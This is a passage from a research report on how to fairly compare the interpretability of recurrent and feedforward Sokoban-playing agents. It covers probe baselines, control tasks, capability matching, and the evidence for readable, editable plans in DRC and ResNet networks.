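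Random vectors likewise serve as a baseline for edits. In the table above, they made the agent take the long route in about 31 percent of cases at layers 1 and 2, perhaps because any large disturbance can push the agent off its usual path. Subtracting the random-vector rates leaves gains of 25, 42 and 77 percentage points for the three layers, so layer 3 leads by much more than it does in the raw success rates. The baseline is only a rough estimate because it comes from five vectors and the results varied widely between them, with a standard deviation of 25.8 points at layer 2.

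Hewitt and Liang proposed a different check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, published in 2019. They studied probes that read grammatical properties of words from language models. For the control task, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The labels carry no linguistic meaning, so a probe can do well on them only by memorising which word has which label. Their measure is

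selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A Sokoban version could assign a random direction to every 3×3 arrangement of walls and train the usual probe to predict that direction. A powerful probe would learn many of these arbitrary pairings, so its success on the real concept would be weaker evidence that the agent represents that concept.

Comparing networks by selectivity introduces its own bias. If one network keeps a clear copy of the walls in its activations and another discards them, the control task is easier on the first network, so its selectivity is lower even if both networks' plans are equally readable. Control tasks also cannot detect when a probe relies on a different concept that correlates with the intended one. For example, the whole-board value probe is very accurate, but Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that it indirectly counts the squares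 the agent will step on, which nearly determines the value.

Description-length probing, which Voita and Titov introduced in 2020, measures how efficiently the activations encode the correct answers. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the answers. The sender transmits them in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its probabilities to compress the next block. The total cost is

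L = −Σ log₂ p_k(answers in block k)

where p_k is the probability from the probe trained on the earlier blocks. The first block has no trained probe and costs the full price. A network gets a short code if the probe becomes accurate after few examples, so the measure rewards concepts that are easy to extract as well as present.

It also deals with the lazy probe from the start of the report. Encoding the answer for each square takes 2.32 bits if all five answers are given equal probability. If boxes will leave six of 64 squares, with the four directions equally common, knowing those frequencies alone reduces this to 0.64 bits, so only a result below 0.64 counts in a probe's favour. For agents with different frequencies, the ratio of the probe's bits to the frequency-only bits is a better comparison than the number of bits. The result still depends on the type of probe and the size of the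 blocks. A wide input also usually needs more examples, which again favours networks with a tidy spatial layout.

Giving every network the same number of tuning attempts also limits the advantage a network could gain from extra tuning, but only among the available methods. If researchers developed those methods on one architecture, ten attempts may be enough for that architecture but useless for others.

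### Random transformers and saliency maps

Sparse autoencoders need no preselected concepts, so an automated score for their features avoids one possible source of bias when comparing architectures. However, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) found that features from language models with random weights scored about as well as features from trained models of the same design. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on both kinds of model, had a language model describe each feature, and scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active.

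A random network keeps much of the structure of its input, so some of its features may be easy to describe simply because they follow particular words. The result therefore does not show that the features of trained models are meaningless. But a high score on this test cannot establish that a network learned something interpretable, so a comparison of two architectures would also need to score an untrained version of each.

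Taufeeque and colleagues found that single channels in the Sokoban DRC already contained every interpretable feature that sparse autoencoders produced. For features that indicate the next move, the autoencoder's F1 was on average 5.9 percentage points lower than the channel's. If they had judged the DRC by its autoencoder features alone, they would have underestimated how interpretable it is.

Saliency maps, such as the Grad-CAM maps behind Pandev's coverage scores, can also mislead. Researchers often infer a strategy from a highlighted region, for example that an agent playing the brick-breaking game Breakout aims for a tunnel through the wall. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020), Atrey, Clary and Jensen turned such inferences about Atari agents into predictions and tested them by changing the game. If the tunnel influences the agent's play, the highlight should follow the tunnel when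 it moves to the other side, but when the experimenters mirrored the bricks to move it, the highlight did not reliably follow.

They concluded that saliency maps are useful for generating hypotheses but do not confirm them. Bush and colleagues cite this work as a reason for avoiding such maps in their Sokoban study. In a comparison of agents, a clean, well-placed highlight could raise an agent's interpretability score even though the explanation it suggests is false.

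### Testing whether people can predict a network

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured human understanding directly. They compared nine image-recognition networks, from the older GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. The set included convolutional networks and vision transformers, as well as versions of the same architecture trained on about 1 million or 400 million images.

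The study sampled about 84 units at random from each network, where a unit is usually one channel. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two further images activated it more. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time. At least 63 people were tested on each network, and each completed 40 scored trials, so about 30 people judged each unit. The example images were either photographs or synthetic pictures optimised to activate the unit as strongly as possible.

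With photographs, participants were right about 80 percent of the time for all nine networks, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. Participants did worse with the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than with GoogLeNet. The networks' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60 to 85 percent, but the more accurate ones were no easier to understand.

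The 80 percent depended on an easy test, in which the two images in each question came from the extremes of the unit's activity. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile. Scores fell sharply, and with synthetic examples they were close to chance. Units that people had understood well in the easy version were not reliably among the best understood in the harder one. A comparable test for game agents would have to include ordinary positions, because an explanation that works only when a plan is obvious may fail for most of an episode.

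The synthetic pictures also depended on settings that suited GoogLeNet, the network on which researchers had mainly developed the technique. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted two important settings separately for every convolutional network, but they could not revisit all the earlier choices. They left the transformers out of this condition because there was no accepted method for generating their pictures. With synthetic pictures, a ResNet trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input significantly outscored every network except GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet's high score may be partly due to the earlier tuning. But tuning can't explain why newer networks also failed to outscore GoogLeNet with photographs, which needed none.

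Averages over a whole network hid a difference between layers. In the two networks trained on 400 million images, later layers were clearly easier to understand than early ones. This pattern was much weaker in the same architectures trained on the smaller dataset. A study could therefore have found that the larger dataset improved interpretability if it sampled only late layers, or reduced it if it sampled only early ones.

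The experiment tested only one trained network per design. It also assumed that individual units represent concepts, which may not hold if a network spreads a concept over many units. Repeating the experiment across seeds might be affordable. The researchers estimate that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. At that rate, testing 84 units with 30 responses each would cost around $315 per network, or about $10,000 for the 32 networks in the earlier sample-size example. Questions about game positions would probably take longer to answer and cost more.

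### Several explanations for one network

A mechanism that reproduces a network's behaviour may not be the only one that does. Méloux and colleagues examined this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough to search exhaustively. Different parts of the same network could each reproduce its behaviour, and different algorithms could each match its activations. The evidence therefore did not single out one explanation, which in statistical terms means the explanation was not identifiable.

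In a comparison between architectures, finding a good explanation is weaker evidence than it appears, because one design may simply allow more explanations that pass the test, making it easier to find one. A partial safeguard is to compare the proposed mechanism with random alternatives of the same size. Suppose an explanation names ten channels as the source of a plan. The experimenter keeps only those ten active and measures how often the agent's moves stay the same, then repeats this with 99 random sets of ten channels. If the proposed set were no better than a random choice, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of beating all 99. The experimenter must run this test on levels that played no part in choosing the channels. The test can show that the proposed channels are better than a random choice, but other sets might also pass.

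### Researcher effort as a confound

How much time people spend on a network affects almost every measure of its interpretability. Taufeeque and colleagues devote their main text to the DRC(3,3) and cover a smaller DRC and a ResNet in an appendix. Bush and colleagues also focus on the DRC(3,3), which they trained for 250 million steps and whose probes they fitted on 3,000 episodes. The DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1) got 100 million steps and 500 episodes. These were sensible choices for papers about one agent, but differences in the agents' measured interpretability may partly reflect how much work went into each.

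Further study can also change how interpretable a single design appears, as it did for the DRC between the 2024 and 2025 accounts. Comparing the 2024 account with that of a thoroughly studied rival would have ranked the DRC too low. The 2025 account is much fuller, so comparing it with an appendix on a ResNet may rank the DRC too high.

A fairer comparison fixes the working hours for each network in advance and records the score as the work proceeds. The curves may cross, since analysts can explain one network's easy features quickly and then make little progress, while another network takes longer to start on but can be explained more fully. Analysts also learn from the first network they study, so half of them should start with one architecture and half with the other, ideally on networks that neither group has seen before. Automated analysis makes the hours easier to equalise, but a tool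 can favour one architecture because it builds on years of earlier work on it, as the synthetic pictures for GoogLeNet showed.

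## Matching agents on capability

Two architectures trained the same way rarely play the game equally well, so comparing designs usually also means comparing agents of different skill. Higher skill can raise or lower a measure of interpretability.

A weak agent may have no plan for a probe to find. An untrained network pushes boxes by accident, and no probe can read from its activations where a box will be twenty moves later, because that depends mostly on chance. Bush and colleagues found that plans emerge in the Sokoban DRC during training, together with the ability to benefit from extra thinking time. Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of this benefit develops in the first 70 million training steps. If only one of two networks has passed that stage, a probe will mainly detect the difference in their training progress.

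A strong agent may have a plan but use a mechanism that is harder to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that more capable language models perform complex tasks in ways that defy simple description. Interpretability may not change in a single direction as capability grows. Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* gives his own interpretation of the views of Olah, an interpretability researcher. It includes a sketch, based on intuition rather than measurement, in which interpretability falls as models outgrow simple rules, recovers as they form clear concepts, and falls again as their concepts become alien to people. In Sokoban, the strong DRC(3,3) is the agent that Taufeeque and colleagues reverse-engineered in most detail, but it also received the most attention.

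The direction can also depend on how interpretability is measured. A maze agent that always heads for the top-right corner has no plan to decode, so it would score badly on a probe for plans. But it would score very well on length of explanation, because one sentence is enough to predict nearly all its moves.

### Equal size, computation and training

The easiest quantity to match is the number of parameters. In Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study, the ResNet has 3.07 million parameters and the DRC(3,3) has 1.29 million, a ratio of 2.4. More than half of each network's parameters are in its 256-unit output layer. Without that layer, the ResNet has about 1.43 million and the DRC about 0.46 million, so the ratio rises to 3.1. A researcher who wants to match the networks by parameter count therefore has to decide whether to include the output layer.

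Published parameter counts are not always reliable. Guez and colleagues list 52.6 million parameters for their Sokoban ResNet and 2.0 million for the DRC(3,3). Taufeeque and colleagues got very different numbers when they rebuilt the networks, and the original team confirmed to them that some of the printed figures were typographical errors.

Agents with equal parameter counts can use different amounts of computation. The DRC(1,1) and DRC(1,9) have the same number of weights, but the DRC(1,1) applies its single layer once per move, while the DRC(1,9) applies it nine times.

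Although the ResNet and the DRC(3,3) differ greatly in size, they use similar amounts of computation per move. Each convolutional weight is applied at all 100 squares of the board, and the DRC uses its recurrent weights three times per move. By this count, the DRC performs about 136 million multiplications per move and the ResNet about 144 million, a difference of about 6 percent.

Matching agents on computation per move does not match them on computation per plan, because the DRC's memory persists between moves. By the tenth move, the DRC may have put ten moves' worth of computation into its current plan. It also sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box, which gives it more passes over the same puzzle.

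Agents that apply the same number of layers per move can still differ in skill. Guez and colleagues compared three DRCs that each perform nine layer applications per move. The DRC(1,9), which repeats a single layer, did worse than the DRC(3,3). The DRC(9,1), which stacks nine different layers, learned more slowly than the DRC(3,3) at first but eventually performed similarly on unfiltered puzzles. When the agents trained on medium levels instead, the DRC(9,1) overtook the DRC(3,3), solving 94 percent compared with 91.5 percent after a billion steps.

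Training experience is the third candidate. Taufeeque and colleagues trained all their networks for 2 billion steps with the same settings, which they had tuned on both the ResNet and the DRC(3,3). The table shows the percentage of levels these two networks solved at different stages of training.

| Training steps | ResNet, unfiltered | DRC(3,3), unfiltered | ResNet, medium | DRC(3,3), medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
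| 100 million | 87.8 | 95.4 | 18.6 | 47.9 |
| 500 million | 93.1 | 97.9 | 39.7 | 66.6 |
| 1 billion | 95.4 | 99.2 | 50.0 | 70.4 |
| 2 billion | 97.9 | 99.3 | 59.4 | 76.6 |

The DRC is ahead in every row, and far ahead on medium levels. Networks trained for the same number of steps also do not learn the same things. After 20 million steps, the DRC(3,3) of Guez and colleagues solved 80 percent of unfiltered test levels and their ResNet solved 14 percent, so the ResNet's experience at that stage contained far fewer solved puzzles.

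### Equal success on easy levels

A researcher could instead stop training each network when it reaches a chosen success rate, but networks matched on one set of levels can still differ on another. In the table, the ResNet after 2 billion steps and the DRC(3,3) after 500 million both solve 97.9 percent of the unfiltered test levels, but the ResNet solves 59.4 percent of the medium levels and the DRC(3,3) solves 66.6 percent. The two networks also differ by a factor of four in training steps and 2.4 in parameters.

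Taufeeque and colleagues draw a more reassuring conclusion from a plot of many checkpoints, the copies of a network saved at different stages of training. They think it suggests that ResNets and DRCs that perform similarly on easier levels also perform similarly on harder ones, though the DRC(1,1) is a slight exception because it does consistently worse. The table gives some support for this. After a billion steps the ResNet solves 95.4 percent of unfiltered levels, the same as the DRC after 100 million, and it solves slightly more of the medium levels, 50.0 percent compared with 47.9.

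The two readings are compatible because success on the easy, unfiltered levels distinguishes poorly between networks that solve nearly all of them. As success on these levels rose from 95.4 to 97.9 percent, the DRC gained 18.7 points on medium levels and the ResNet gained 9.4, or roughly seven and four points for each point gained on easy levels. The easy test has 1,000 levels, so 97.9 percent means 21 failures, and the margin of error is about 0.9 points for each network. A real difference of one or two points on easy levels could therefore go undetected and still account for the whole gap on medium levels.

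The example shows that equal scores on the easy set are weak evidence of equal skill on the medium set. Researchers who intend to probe the agents on medium levels should therefore match them on medium levels. The DRC would reach the ResNet's 59.4 percent somewhere between 100 and 500 million steps. The example does not establish that the DRC has a special advantage on harder puzzles. The figures also come from one chosen network per design, and other seeds could give a different gap.

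Guez and colleagues filtered the medium set with an agent whose memory they erased before every move, so that it played as a feedforward network. This may put the ResNet at a disadvantage on that set. They filtered the hard set with a DRC(3,3) whose memory was intact, which may favor the ResNet. Two agents that score equally on one set could score differently on the other for this reason alone.

Agents with equal success rates can still behave differently. At a 97.9 percent success rate, the ResNet's average reward on unfiltered levels is 10.29 and the DRC's is 10.21. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so the difference amounts to a little under one step per level, if failures lower the two networks' averages by about the same amount. A stricter match would also compare solution lengths, how often each agent traps a box or runs out of time, and how often they choose the same move in the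 same position.

Matching agents on behaviour comes closest to isolating the internal mechanism, but it covers only the situations that the researchers test. Some behaviour also cannot be matched. In Guez and colleagues' tests, extra thinking steps at the start of a level raised the DRC's success on medium levels by about 5 percent, but such steps cannot help a ResNet. Requiring both agents to respond alike to the extra steps would exclude the feature under study.

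### The problem with using only levels that both solve

Another option is to keep the agents as they are and measure interpretability only on levels that both solve. This excludes the moves the DRC makes after it detects that a level is lost, when it walks in circles until the time limit. A probe's score on those moves reveals little about planning.

But keeping only the levels that both agents solve tends to select easier ones. The agents solve 59.4 and 66.6 percent of the medium set, so the shared levels could make up anywhere from 26.0 to 59.4 percent of it. Taufeeque and colleagues found that levels the DRC solves only after extra thinking have longer optimal solutions, so long puzzles, where a plan matters most, are the most likely to be excluded.

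A hypothetical example shows how much the result can change when agents are compared only on levels they both solve. Suppose that half the levels are short and half are long. Agent A solves 90 percent of the short levels and 30 percent of the long ones, while agent B solves 90 percent and 44 percent. A probe for the plan scores 0.90 on both agents in short levels, but in long levels it scores 0.60 on A and 0.80 on B. Over all levels, B leads by 0.10. If the agents succeed independently within each type, only 14 percent of the levels they both solve are long, so B's lead on those levels is about 0.03, even though neither agent has changed.

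Looking only at solved levels also biases the comparison within the long levels. An agent with an unreliable plan still solves some of them, and in those cases the plan was probably good enough, so the successes make the plan seem more reliable than it is. The effect is larger for the weaker agent because a larger share of its attempts is excluded.

It is better to choose levels by a property that does not depend on either agent, such as the length of the shortest solution. Taufeeque and colleagues published optimal solutions to Boxoban levels, which they computed with A*, a standard search algorithm. Researchers can use these to give both agents the same mix of levels with short and long solutions, then report results for solved and unsolved levels separately.

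### Plotting interpretability against skill

Matching at one success rate uses one point from each network's training. A stronger design saves many checkpoints, measures skill and interpretability at each, and draws a curve for each architecture. If I(s) is the average interpretability score at skill s, the comparison becomes

D(s) = I_DRC(s) − I_ResNet(s)

for every s that both designs reach. The curves may stay a constant distance apart, meet at high skill or cross. A single matched pair could not distinguish these cases.

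Gao and colleagues set a precedent with language models, training small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. They measured capability by the error in predicting the next token, and interpretability by the number of connections in the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. With the total size fixed, removing more weights gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both capability and interpretability.

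Among the fixed-size networks, greater capability came with less interpretability, but plotting the whole range showed that this trade-off depends on size. Gao and colleagues also compared a sparse and an ordinary network with equal prediction error and found that the sparse network's circuits were about 16 times smaller. The networks were matched only on capability, since sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary ones of comparable capability. The comparison also relies on one definition of interpretability, which they acknowledge does not capture everything people mean by the word. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds evidence from a different measure, reporting that a substantial share of the remaining weights in sparse models had explanations of their own, far more than in ordinary models.

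In Sokoban, the curves would need closely spaced checkpoints. On medium levels, the DRC's scores in the table run from 47.9 to 76.6 percent and the ResNet's from 18.6 to 59.4, so they overlap only between 47.9 and 59.4. Earlier DRC checkpoints would extend the overlap downwards, but extending it upwards would require a better ResNet. Outside the overlap, a comparison requires extrapolating one of the curves.

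Checkpoints with equal skill still differ in how long they have trained. The DRC reaches a given score much earlier than the ResNet, and a network's methods can change as training continues. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the DRC's gain from thinking steps on medium levels peaked early and then slowly declined, even as its success rate kept rising. They speculate that the network got better at judging when to think. Longer training alone might likewise give a network tidier representations.

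Researchers can test whether skill alone explains the scores by training agents to the same skill in different ways, for example by training a small DRC for a long time and stopping a large DRC early. If both agents fall on the same curve of score against skill, training time and size probably matter little once skill is equal. If they do not, the researchers need to vary training time and size as well.

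Picking seeds to match agents on capability is riskier. If ResNets usually play worse than DRCs, a matched pair may consist of an unusually good ResNet and an unusually poor DRC. Whatever made those runs unusual could also affect how interpretable the agents are. Using every seed to draw the curves avoids choosing such pairs by hand.

### Training both designs to imitate one teacher

Imitation brings the agents' skill closer together during training instead of matching them afterwards. A teacher plays a large set of levels, and each student network learns to predict the teacher's moves. For a recording of T moves, training minimises

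L = −(1/T) Σ log π(a_t | x_1, …, x_t)

where a_t is the teacher's move at step t and π is the probability that the student gives it after seeing the observations x_1 to x_t. A ResNet uses only the latest observation, while a DRC can use the whole sequence. Both students receive the same positions and the same correct answers, so neither can gain an advantage by exploring better.

Guez and colleagues ran a limited version of this experiment. They trained a DRC(3,3) and a DRC(1,1) to imitate the same expert policy from recordings of its play. The two had similar errors on small training sets, but the DRC(3,3) predicted the expert's moves more accurately on new levels. Training on the same data therefore did not make them equally skilled. They did not measure interpretability, and both students were recurrent, so the experiment does not show whether a feedforward student would be harder to interpret.

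The choice of teacher can favour one student. A DRC teacher's move depends on its memory as well as the board, so it may make different moves on two visits to the same position. A ResNet student would receive the same input both times and could never learn to reproduce both moves. It would also learn to copy the teacher's walks in circles, which give the DRC time for more computation but are useless to a ResNet.

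The published A* solutions avoid this problem because they come from a search algorithm that belongs to neither design. But many levels have several equally short solutions, and the recording contains only the one the algorithm returned. A student that picks another solution is penalized for an equally good move.

Small differences in imitation accuracy also accumulate. If a student copies each move correctly 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 30 moves without a deviation 74 percent of the time. At 99.5 percent accuracy, that rises to 86 percent. After a mistake, the student may face positions that the teacher's recordings don't cover. The teacher could label these positions too, but A* can take from a few seconds to 15 minutes to solve a single level, so a trained network would be a much faster teacher.

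Researchers should therefore still measure skill in free play and plot the curves described above. Imitation makes the curves easier to compare because both students learned from the same examples, but results from imitation might not hold for networks that learn from reward.

### When architecture works through skill

A serious objection to matching is that it can hide part of an architecture's effect. If recurrence makes an agent more skilful, and skilful agents have clearer plans, then recurrence affects interpretability partly through skill, and holding skill fixed removes that part of the effect. A researcher who finds no difference between matched agents might wrongly conclude that recurrence does not matter.

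Suppose that both designs train for 2 billion steps and reach the medium-level success rates in the table, 59.4 percent for the ResNet and 76.6 percent for the DRC. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the probe score is 0.74 for the ResNet, 0.86 for the DRC, and 0.78 for an earlier DRC checkpoint that also solves 59.4 percent of medium levels. The difference between the designs is then 0.12 after equal training and 0.04 at equal skill. The remaining 0.08 appears as the DRC improves from 59.4 to 76.6 percent.

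The difference of 0.12 is the total effect of choosing the DRC under that training budget. It matters to a developer who has a fixed training budget and wants to know which design will be easier to explain. Matching the agents on capability would be wrong for that purpose, because it would remove the effect of the extra skill gained by choosing the DRC.

The difference of 0.04 is the effect at a fixed level of skill, which statisticians call a controlled direct effect. It is relevant to someone asking whether a recurrent design is easier to interpret than an equally skilled feedforward one, or to a developer who will train any design only until it reaches a required success rate. It may vary with the skill level chosen, so researchers should report it across the range that both designs reach.

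The remaining 0.08 is harder to interpret. It is the change in the DRC's score between two checkpoints that differ in training time as well as skill, so attributing it to skill would require evidence that the extra training had not made the plan easier to read in some other way. A ResNet might gain more or less over the same range, but the ResNet in the table never reached 76.6 percent.

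## Recurrent and feedforward networks on Sokoban

Two research groups have used similar probes to look for plans in both recurrent and feedforward Sokoban agents. Their results bear directly on whether an agent needs memory for its plan to be readable, but they aren't a controlled comparison because the networks also differ in depth, size and skill.

### Which networks gained from time to think

Recurrent Sokoban agents first attracted attention because they played well. Guez and colleagues compared seven designs on the unfiltered levels to find out whether a generic network could match those with planning built into their structure. Three designs imitate a planning method. I2A runs simulated futures through a learned model of the game, ATreeC arranges its computation as a search tree, and VIN repeats a calculation that spreads value estimates from square to square. The other four are generic.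 One, the 1D LSTM(3,3), stacks and repeats its layers like the DRC(3,3), but its memory is a flat list of numbers instead of a grid.

| Network | Type | Solved after 20 million steps (%) | Solved after 1 billion steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Recurrent, grid memory | 80 | 99 |
| ResNet | Feedforward, grid activations | 14 | 96 |
| Plain convolutional network | Feedforward, grid activations | 25 | 92 |
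| I2A | Planning built in | 21 | 84 |
| 1D LSTM(3,3) | Recurrent, flat memory | 5 | 74 |
| ATreeC | Planning built in | 1 | 57 |
| VIN | Planning built in | 12 | 56 |

The DRC solved the most levels, even though it has no built-in planning structure. But the flat recurrent network solved fewer than either feedforward convolutional network, so memory alone was not enough to do well at Sokoban. On this measure, the grid layout seems to have mattered more than the memory. The comparison lacks a flat feedforward network, so it can't show whether memory helps more when the memory has a grid layout.

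The first hint that the DRC might be planning was that it played better with extra thinking steps, just as a program that searches through possible moves does better with more time. With up to ten of these steps, the DRCs of Guez and colleagues solved more medium levels, but a flat LSTM did not improve. The LSTM may have lacked the grid memory needed to use the extra computation, or it may have played too poorly to have a plan worth refining.

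The DRC, trained only on levels with four boxes, also generalized to levels with more. With seven boxes, the success rate of the DRC(3,3) fell by 3.5 percent, compared with 18.5 percent for the smaller DRC(1,1) and 34 percent in the published results for I2A.

This evidence is all behavioral. A recurrent network might benefit from extra time simply because its memory takes several passes to settle after a new level appears. Bush and colleagues therefore asked whether the DRC's memory contained something that looked like a plan and affected its moves.

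### One square of the board, one place in memory

They probed every square for the agent's approach direction as well as the direction of the next box push. The approach direction is the side from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't step there again. Across the whole board, the two concepts show the agent's intended route and the routes of its boxes.

Bush and colleagues also tested the reverse of both concepts, which is how the agent leaves a square and how a box arrives on one. One-square probes did moderately worse on the reversed agent concept and slightly worse on the reversed box concept. This fits the rules of the game, since the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square.

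The network does not appear to spread each answer over neighbouring positions, because a 3×3 probe does little better than a one-square probe. For the agent's approach direction at layer 2, the larger probe raises the average of the published class scores only from 0.86 to 0.89, compared with a rise from 0.23 to 0.46 on the raw board. Widening the patch to 5×5 or 7×7 also helped little on the DRC's memory compared with the raw board.

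This is the main evidence for spatial alignment, the correspondence between positions in the network's activations and squares of the board. The alignment is less complete at layer 1, where the wider probe raises the score from 0.80 to 0.88.

The alignment comes partly from the architecture, because the memory has the same 8×8 layout as the playable board. The network has to learn the rest in training. Whether a box will leave a square can depend on a wall or target at the other end of the level, and the network has to represent the answer at that square's position. A convolutional ResNet that keeps the board's full resolution can also learn to do this, so alignment on Sokoban is not limited to recurrent networks.

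The same probe vectors can redirect the agent. Bush and colleagues designed a set of levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path. They added the "never" vector to the memory at squares on the short path, and the vector for the required direction at the start of the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long path in 94.6, 90.1 and 98.8 percent of trials when they edited layers 1, 2 and 3. With random vectors, the rates were 33.7, 29.8 and 27.8 percent, but with standard deviations above 30 points at every layer. In the examples they show, the decoded plan also switched to the long path, so the edits seem to have changed the whole plan, not only the next move.

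They then used edits to help the agent rather than mislead it. In 200 further levels, one box stood next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lay at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocked the corridor. The agent solved none of the levels because it made this mistake every time, but it solved the vast majority when given thinking steps first. Edits could replace the thinking steps. Editing the agent's memory to represent a move into the corridor worked well at layer 2. Editing it to represent the correct push of the first box did no better than random vectors at layer 2, but worked much better at layer 3.

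### Nine layer applications arranged in three ways

For each move, DRC(1,9) runs one layer nine times, DRC(3,3) runs three layers three times, and DRC(9,1) runs nine layers once. Because all three apply nine layers per move, they are the closest thing to a controlled series in this work.

| | DRC(1,9) | DRC(3,3) | DRC(9,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 100 million | 250 million | 100 million |
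| Unseen levels solved (%) | 84.9 | 97.3 | 94.2 |
| Layers that represent box pushes well | Its only layer | All three | 6, 7 and 8 |
| Layers that represent the agent's approach well | Its only layer | All three | 8 and 9 |

All three networks have readable plans that edits can change, so a recurrent agent needs neither a stack of layers nor repetition within a move to have such a plan. The decoded plan also becomes more accurate during five thinking steps in each network. Those five steps involve 45 layer applications in every case, but 45 ticks for the DRC(1,9), 15 for the DRC(3,3) and five for the DRC(9,1).

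The arrangement does affect where and when the plan appears. The DRC(9,1) holds the plan at only some of its layers, and Bush and colleagues report that it takes more moves to form one than the other two networks. It also improves more with thinking time, as five thinking steps let it solve an additional 5.3 percent of medium levels, compared with 0.8 percent for the DRC(1,9).

The DRC(3,3) was trained for two and a half times as long as the others, so the fairest comparison is between the DRC(1,9) and the DRC(9,1). These two still differ in size. In the DRCs that Taufeeque and colleagues built in 2024, each additional layer adds about 149,000 parameters, so with that design the DRC(1,9) would have about 0.99 million parameters and the DRC(9,1) about 2.18 million. The DRC(9,1) also carries nine grids of memory from move to move instead of one, and its success rate on unseen levels is about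 nine percentage points higher. Any of these differences could explain why its plans improve more with time.

A more basic limit is that the series varies how recurrent networks arrange their computation but includes no network without recurrent memory.

### A plan in a network without memory

Bush and colleagues trained a network with no memory, a ResNet with 24 blocks. Each block has two convolutions with 32 channels and keeps the board at full resolution. The ResNet and the DRC(3,3) were both trained for 250 million steps with the same method, but they differ in depth, since the ResNet performs 48 convolutions in sequence per move.

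The ResNet also represents both concepts at the squares they concern. Single-square probes for box pushes improve until about layer 10 and then get worse, while those for the agent's approach improve until about layer 16. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network first computes how to move the boxes and then what the agent must do to move them that way. The DRC(9,1) shows the same order, so this order seems to come with a deep stack of different layers, whether or not the network has a memory.

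Decoding the ResNet's plan layer by layer shows routes that extend from boxes and from targets, as in the DRC. In one level, the early layers sent two boxes to the same target and later layers sent one of them elsewhere. This evidence is thin because it comes from the first move of four levels, and the network had a working plan by layer 10 in only two of them.

Edits also change the ResNet's behaviour. They were very successful at layer 1, even though the concepts are easier to read at later layers. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms its first plan at layer 1 and then refines it, which would make the early version especially easy to change. The best layer for an edit may also depend on how much computation follows it. An edit at the first block passes through 23 more blocks before the network chooses a move, but an edit at block 20 passes through only four. In a DRC, even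 a late edit gets further processing, because the last layer's output returns to the first layer at the next tick.

The probe vectors had to be scaled up by a factor of four to work in the ResNet, whereas the main results for the DRC(3,3) used no scaling. The DRC(9,1), which has memory, also needed a factor of four, so the ResNet's lack of memory probably doesn't explain the difference.

Bush and colleagues examined one trained ResNet and call their results preliminary. Still, one feedforward agent with a readable plan that responds to edits is enough to show that an agent can have such a plan without memory.

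### Two similar scores from different tests

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), the second group to compare the two designs, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. The F1 score for box directions was 86.4 percent for the DRC(3,3) and 84.5 percent for their nine-block ResNet.

The two scores come from unequal tests:

- **Levels.** The DRC played hard levels, whereas the ResNet played medium ones, of which it solved 59.9 percent.
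- **Probe width.** The DRC's probe read 192 numbers per square, or 64 from each of three layers. The ResNet's read 1,024, taken from every block.
- **Timing.** The DRC's data left out the first five steps of each episode, when its plan is still forming.

Easier levels and a wider probe probably raise the ResNet's score, while leaving out the early steps probably raises the DRC's. The net effect is unknown, so we can't use the 1.9-point gap to rank the two networks. The scores do support the weaker claim that a linear probe can predict box movements well from either network. The ResNet's plan also reaches far ahead. Its probe predicted moves 50 steps ahead with 80 percent accuracy, compared with at least 90 percent for the DRC on its own levels.

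Taufeeque and colleagues then probed each layer of the ResNet separately. The score rose over the first four layers but reached only 63.9 percent, about 20 points below the score of a probe that read all the layers together. They infer that different layers probably compute different parts of the plan. An analyst who looked at only one layer would therefore miss much of what the network has computed.

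The smallest recurrent network, the DRC(1,1), further weakens the case for recurrence. Taufeeque and colleagues give its F1 score as 72.3 percent in their text and 60 percent in a figure caption, both well below the ResNet's 84.5. They don't explain the discrepancy, but the caption may refer to a different measurement, since it also gives the DRC(3,3) 84 percent instead of 86.4. The DRC(1,1)'s probe predicted the near future well and the distant future poorly.

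The DRC(1,1) also plays worse than the ResNet, and the ResNet plays worse than the DRC(3,3), so the three networks rank in the same order by probe score as by skill. This is what one would expect if good players have clearer plans and memory matters mainly because it improves play.

Taufeeque and colleagues' appendix on the ResNet reports probes but no edits, so it supports the prediction half of their definition but not the causality half. In their introduction, they nonetheless say they found a causal plan representation in that network. Bush and colleagues' edits provide causal evidence for a plan in a feedforward network, but they used a different ResNet.

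### Plans that improve from move to move

The two designs differ most clearly in how their plans change over time. When the DRC(3,3) is given thinking steps, the routes that the probe decodes from its memory grow longer and better match what the agent eventually does. The same happens in the DRC(1,1), although its plans are weaker. The ResNet computes its plan from scratch at every move, so the decoded plan improves only from layer to layer within a move and is no better after several moves than at the start.

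The improvement helps explain why thinking time raises the DRC's success rate. Six thinking steps raised it by 4.7 percent in tests by Taufeeque and colleagues. In the levels that the agent solved only with thinking time, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it had no thinking time. In one example, it blocked one box while moving another, but with thinking time it moved the boxes in an order that left room for both.

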